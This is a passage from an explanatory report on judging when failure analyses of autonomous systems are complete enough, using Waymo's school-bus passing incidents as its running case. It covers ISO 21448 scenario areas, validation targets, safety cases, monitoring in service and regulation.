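Defenders of autonomous systems fairly object that a count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail and a comparison with whoever would otherwise do the job. A long list of people who drove past stopped school buses or into floodwater would not by itself show that people should stop driving.

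Crash rates are often impossible to calculate because mileage figures are missing. IIHS points out that robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

A human baseline also changes how to interpret the results of *Humanity's First Exam*. When Kelly and colleagues gave people the original question from each of the 136 families, 90.8% of individual answers were right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody measured how reliably people answer over repeated tries. If their errors were independent, someone with that success rate would get 16 tries in a row right only about 21% of the time. The exam therefore shows that the models are less reliable than their single-try scores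 suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

The baseline can also mislead if it is only an average. In a larger set of trial questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning (76% to 77%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The models showed the reverse order on the final questions, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. A supervisor who expects a machine to struggle with what people find hard would check its mathematics most closely, even though the models made more errors on vision.

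A company does not need a human baseline to justify a repair. Suppose that human drivers illegally passed 1 in 100 stopped school buses and an autonomous car passed 4 in 10,000. The car would make this error 25 times less often, but its maker should still correct the planner if that would halve the remaining failures. A comparison with human performance becomes essential when nobody can remove a failure and someone has to decide whether to use the system anyway.

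### Combining the results in a decision to deploy

A decision to deploy a system requires both its average performance and its known failures. The average helps a company or regulator judge whether the system is better than the alternative under the conditions tested. The known failures help them set the terms of its use. For each failure, they can require a repair, exclude the situation from the operational design domain, have a person check the system's work, or accept the risk.

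Good average performance is a poor reason to accept a severe failure that the company could avoid. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to normal service, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable on its own. Swedish radiologists provided such a check by reading every mammogram themselves.

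California combined the two kinds of result in roughly this way in November 2026. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets, where their crash record is good.

Past failures can also become tests for the next version, and pass^k is a better measure for these tests than an average score. Suppose a company keeps recordings of 200 situations that its cars once handled badly and replays them before each release. A score of 97% would mean that six known failures had come back. The company should require the software to handle all 200, repeatedly and with small variations, or explain why a failure no longer matters.

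Some failures, such as misreading cones on city streets, are hard to fix and hard to avoid by restricting where the cars drive. The company then has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of the service. Its crash figures already include any injuries that misread cones have caused on surface streets. To account for crashes that are possible but haven't happened, it needs to estimate how often the cars misread cones and how serious the consequences could be.

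## When an analysis is complete enough

A company that knows its cars misread cones can estimate the risk from that failure. It also has to judge how much risk remains from failures nobody has found, and when to stop looking for them.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard ISO 21448 covers cars that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. The table shows how some school-bus scenarios might have been sorted in August 2025.

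| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: The car meets a stopped bus in good light and waits | Area 2: Low sun hides the bus's red lights from the cameras |
| Unknown | Area 4: The bus is towing another bus, and the car waits anyway | Area 3: The software decides that it is blocking a bus that has stopped on purpose |

Developers reduce the danger from the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They can't do this directly for area 3, because they don't know which hazardous scenarios it contains. They first have to find a scenario, which then moves to area 2. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains this step when describing the process for a pedestrian-braking system. Koopman and Widen describe the standard's method as shrinking the unknown hazardous group until no unreasonable risk remains.

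*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, which does not measure risk. One unknown scenario that arises every school day can matter more than a thousand that each arise once in a century. A developer who has moved 5,000 scenarios out of area 3 has therefore not shown how much safer the car is.

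Analysts also need to redo the grid after each software release. Before August 2025, "the car waits for a school bus" probably belonged in area 1. The new prediction method made the scenario hazardous, though everybody still knew about it and had reason to think it was safe. An analyst who looked only for unfamiliar scenarios would have skipped it.

### Showing that little is left

Developers need two numbers to show that area 3 is small enough. The *acceptance criterion* is how much remaining risk they will tolerate. The *validation target* is how much testing, in hours or miles, would show that the car meets the criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) reports that developers mostly base the criterion on records of human crashes and deaths. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that ISO 21448 suggests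 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but leaves developers to supply the figures.

Here is how the two numbers might be connected for the school bus, with invented figures. Suppose a company will accept one serious injury to a child per billion encounters with a bus that has its signals on. Most illegal passes hurt nobody, so the company can work backwards:

- A child is in the car's path in 1 of 50 illegal passes.
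- The car fails to avoid the child in 1 of 20 of those cases.
- The injury is serious in half of those.

One illegal pass in 2,000 then causes a serious injury, so the company can tolerate 2 illegal passes per million encounters. By the rule of three, it would need 1.5 million encounters without an illegal pass to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At 5,000 encounters a week, the test would take almost six years, and the software would change many times before it finished. The company could loosen the criterion, or rely partly on simulation, but the simulated results wouldn't cover whatever the simulator leaves out. It could also argue that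 the car rarely hits a child even when it passes a bus illegally, but then it would need good evidence for the 1 in 20.

### Why no list can be shown to be complete

The difficulty is more general than a shortage of miles. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To show that a list of failures is complete, an analyst has to show that nothing is missing from it.
2. Analysts derive the list from a description of the system and its surroundings, such as a control structure, a table of steps or a simulator.
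3. Every description of an open setting leaves something out, and studying the description can't reveal what.
4. Tests on real roads can reveal an omission, but a clean test shows only that omissions seldom matter in the conditions tested.
5. Therefore nobody can show that the list is complete.

The third premise is weaker for closed systems, such as the driverless train on its fenced track. Engineers can even prove that a railway signalling program never gives two trains the same stretch of track at once, by having a computer check every state of the program. The proof doesn't cover events outside the program, such as someone leaving a tool on the rails.

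An analyst can also make a list complete by making it vague. "The car moves when it should wait, or waits when it should move" covers practically every failure to yield to a school bus, but is useless to an engineer because it contains no causes. The four types of unsafe control action in STPA are a better compromise. They cover the ways a command can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts.

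The conclusion refutes any company's claim to have found every failure. But a company only needs to show that the failures it hasn't found cause little enough harm, and the fourth premise allows for that. A company also can't use the argument to excuse leaving out something foreseeable, such as a school bus on American roads.

### Rules for stopping

An analysis has no natural end, so a team can decide in advance what will count as enough. It might check every command against every hazard, then keep meeting until it finds no new severe failures in two consecutive sessions, and then test until it reaches the validation target.

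The rule about meetings is the weakest part, because an unproductive session may only mean that the same tired people have run out of ideas. The statistical part is better, but a team can defeat it by repeating the test. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the engineers respond to each failed test with a change that does nothing and then start again, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. A good stopping rule therefore also covers what happens after a failed test. It might require the team to explain the failure and show that the change removes it before the count restarts.

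Some failures are bad enough that engineers prefer not to rely on a rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. For a robotaxi, such a requirement might be that the car never sets off while its sensors show an extended stop arm. Engineers can verify that the planner meets this requirement, even though they can't guarantee that the sensors will detect the arm.

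### A second team

Another answer is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many items both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In the English hospital study of FMEA, two teams each listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. The second team found 34% of the first team's failures. If it also found 34% of all failures, there were about 50 ÷ 0.34 = 147 in total. The teams found 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither found.

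The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Teams tend to notice the same obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams with the same training could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. The estimate also doesn't show which failures are missing, such as the missed doses in that study.

### Language models as analysts

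Using a language model as a second team takes little effort and seems to widen coverage. In the radiotherapy study described earlier, about 42% of the models' suggestions were new failure modes, 23% were meaningless or irrelevant, and the rest were duplicates. An expert therefore has to discard more than half of the suggestions, which is tolerable when reading each one takes a minute.

Those figures don't show how often the models missed real failures, only how often their suggestions were spurious, because the study started with a finished human analysis and counted what the models added. To measure misses, researchers would have to give a model the system's description without the human list and count how many of the listed failures it found. Even then, the human list would be an imperfect standard, because experts may reject a real failure as spurious if they find it hard to believe. Incidents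 that happened after the analysis would be a better test, provided the model had not read about them. For example, a model asked today how a robotaxi might fail at a school bus has probably learned the answer from the news.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues (2023) compared ways of dividing the work between people and ChatGPT when applying STPA to an emergency braking system and a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to work without people, but thought that a carefully designed collaboration could do better than human experts alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so the finding about unreliability may be out of date.

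Unlike five independent teams, five models are likely to miss the same hazards, because they were trained on much of the same text, including published hazard analyses. A company should be wary of treating their agreement as a sign that the list is nearly complete. The safest use is to let people write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions can add to it without steering it.

### Safety cases

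UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It requires a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses to judge whether its software is ready, and an independent assessment of that case. The standard contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or require a particular design.

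Part of a safety case for the school bus could look like this. The last column lists observations that would show the claim to be false. UL 4600 calls such measurements *safety performance indicators*.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises active signals | Detection tests by type of bus, lighting and distance | A pass in which the software never registered the signals |
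| Once stopped, the car stays stopped | Replays of recorded stops through the complete software | A car that sets off because of a competing rule |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Checks of answers to real queries | A "No" while the stop arm is out |
| The company learns of every illegal pass | Comparison of its own logs with school-bus cameras | A citation for an event that its logs had not flagged |

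Writing the claims down makes it easier to see which ones an incident affects. The events of autumn 2025 undermine the second claim, and the Austin event of 12 January undermines the third.

The main objection to safety cases is that companies write them to reach a conclusion they already favour. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption.

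Touzet and colleagues, who write about advanced AI in general, make the related point that a safety case is not a substitute for a thorough search for scenarios, since its purpose is to support a claim. They recommend feeding the search results into the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how much work even a modest safety case takes. It contains a complete one for a single learned component, a pedestrian detector that runs only in a simulator, under deliberately simple conditions.

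### Monitoring cars in service

The remaining option is to accept that the list is incomplete and keep revising it. ISO (2022) devotes a clause of the standard to the period after release and describes a process for evaluating and resolving new problems. One task is to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

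Monitoring is only useful if somebody can see the failure. A car that never recognised a school bus may not record that it passed one, so a company that searches its own logs for "passed a school bus" can miss its worst errors. Cameras on the buses don't rely on the car recognising the bus. According to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Austin had recently fitted cameras to the stop arms of its buses, which is probably one reason so many of the known incidents come from there. Similar incidents elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

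A monitoring plan also needs a trigger for reopening the analysis, or each new incident can look like an exception.

### The recall query of November 2026

Waymo's school-bus fix is a fair test of when an analysis is complete enough. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

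Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA, in the document opening its query, wrote of "a large number of reported incidents" and said "a majority" of those it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The agency listed eight citations from the Austin district but marked Waymo's own count and the total as confidential. A query is an early step and not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

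"A majority" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty behaviour was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November. If NHTSA's count runs to the opening of the query, it includes about 37 school weeks after that date. A fix that removed three-quarters of the incidents could still leave slightly more after the date than before it, even if the fleet had not grown. Judging the fix requires the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for the number of such encounters for each car in its December 2025 information request, so it may have the figures.

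Some of the public counts from Austin are dated. Austin ISD, the school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that it had recorded 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry students. Waymo refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), and a 20th citation followed on 1 December. The count was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

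That makes five more violations in about five school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the old rate, one would expect seven or eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. These counts therefore can't show whether the November update helped, only that it didn't solve the problem.

The absence of citations since March is more informative. If the rate were still one a week, about 20 school weeks without a citation would be practically impossible by luck. Either Waymo's later changes worked, or cities stopped issuing citations for some other reason. In early February, Peña said Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already made some further software fixes, The Verge reported.

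### Three explanations

The incidents may have continued after November 2025 because Waymo fixed the wrong cause, because it fixed only some of several causes, or because the update introduced a new failure. Waymo could tell these explanations apart by replaying recorded incidents in a simulator with the software from before and after the update.

| Explanation | Autumn incident, new software | Later incident, old software |
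|---|---|---|
| Waymo fixed the wrong cause | The car still drives on | The car drives on |
| There were several causes | The car waits | The car drives on |
| The update introduced a new failure | The car waits | The car waits |

The replay would have to include any messages from remote assistants. More than one explanation can be true, since different incidents may give different results.

Little public evidence suggests that Waymo fixed the wrong cause. Its engineers could inspect records of what the software had inferred in each incident, and they identified a specific sequence of decisions. But the company has not published those records, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis.

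The evidence for several causes is much better. On 12 January the car requested help and received a wrong answer, a problem the November update did not address. Austin alone recorded more violations than the number of citations Waymo linked to the recalled behaviour. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The recalled behaviour can't explain any that came before the 20 August release, but the district did not give separate dates. Waymo has also worked with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns, which suggests that its cars sometimes had trouble detecting the signals.

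The same update made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so it may have introduced a new failure. For example, a car that was more careful about staying stopped might ask for help more often and so receive more wrong answers. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that the incidents looked like the result of a shift towards a single network that handles most of the driving. Her conjecture comes from outside the company and would fit either a second cause or a new failure.

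The most likely explanation on this evidence is that the cars passed school buses for several reasons. Waymo stated in the NHTSA recall filing that the software no longer ranks making way above waiting for a school bus. That could be true, and the cars could still have gone on passing buses for other reasons. A safety case would have separated the claim that the ranking was fixed from the claim that the cars had stopped passing buses. A fault tree with "car passes a bus with active signals" at the top would have prompted the engineers to look for other causes before they called the remedy complete.

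Monitoring could have helped even sooner. On 4 December, the district showed Waymo the violation of 1 December. Six days later, the company filed the recall and described the remedy as already applied. A rule that any illegal pass after 17 November reopens the analysis would have required the filing to address that violation. Waymo may have been investigating it by then, but the filing contains nothing about it.

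### What the rules require

Much of the guidance on such analyses is voluntary. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, extends the car-safety standards to AI components. It covers the AI system's safety analysis, its training data, the argument that it is safe, and measures during operation. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard, and companies must follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

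UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires a manufacturer to show the approval authority its analysis of hazards, including those that arise without a fault, and to monitor the system in use. The UN's broader text on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, relies on a safety case, an audited safety management system and reporting on vehicles in service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead, and NHTSA acts mainly when it suspects a defect. It can demand a company's analysis of causes and failure modes, as it did from Waymo, and the penalty for not answering can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

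Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a continuous risk management process. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reassess them using data from the system's use, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults, but neither article requires a complete list of failures.

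The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to many medical AI products, such as a network that detects fractures, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. The articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law, but the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. A robotaxi maker would be subject to them through those rules.
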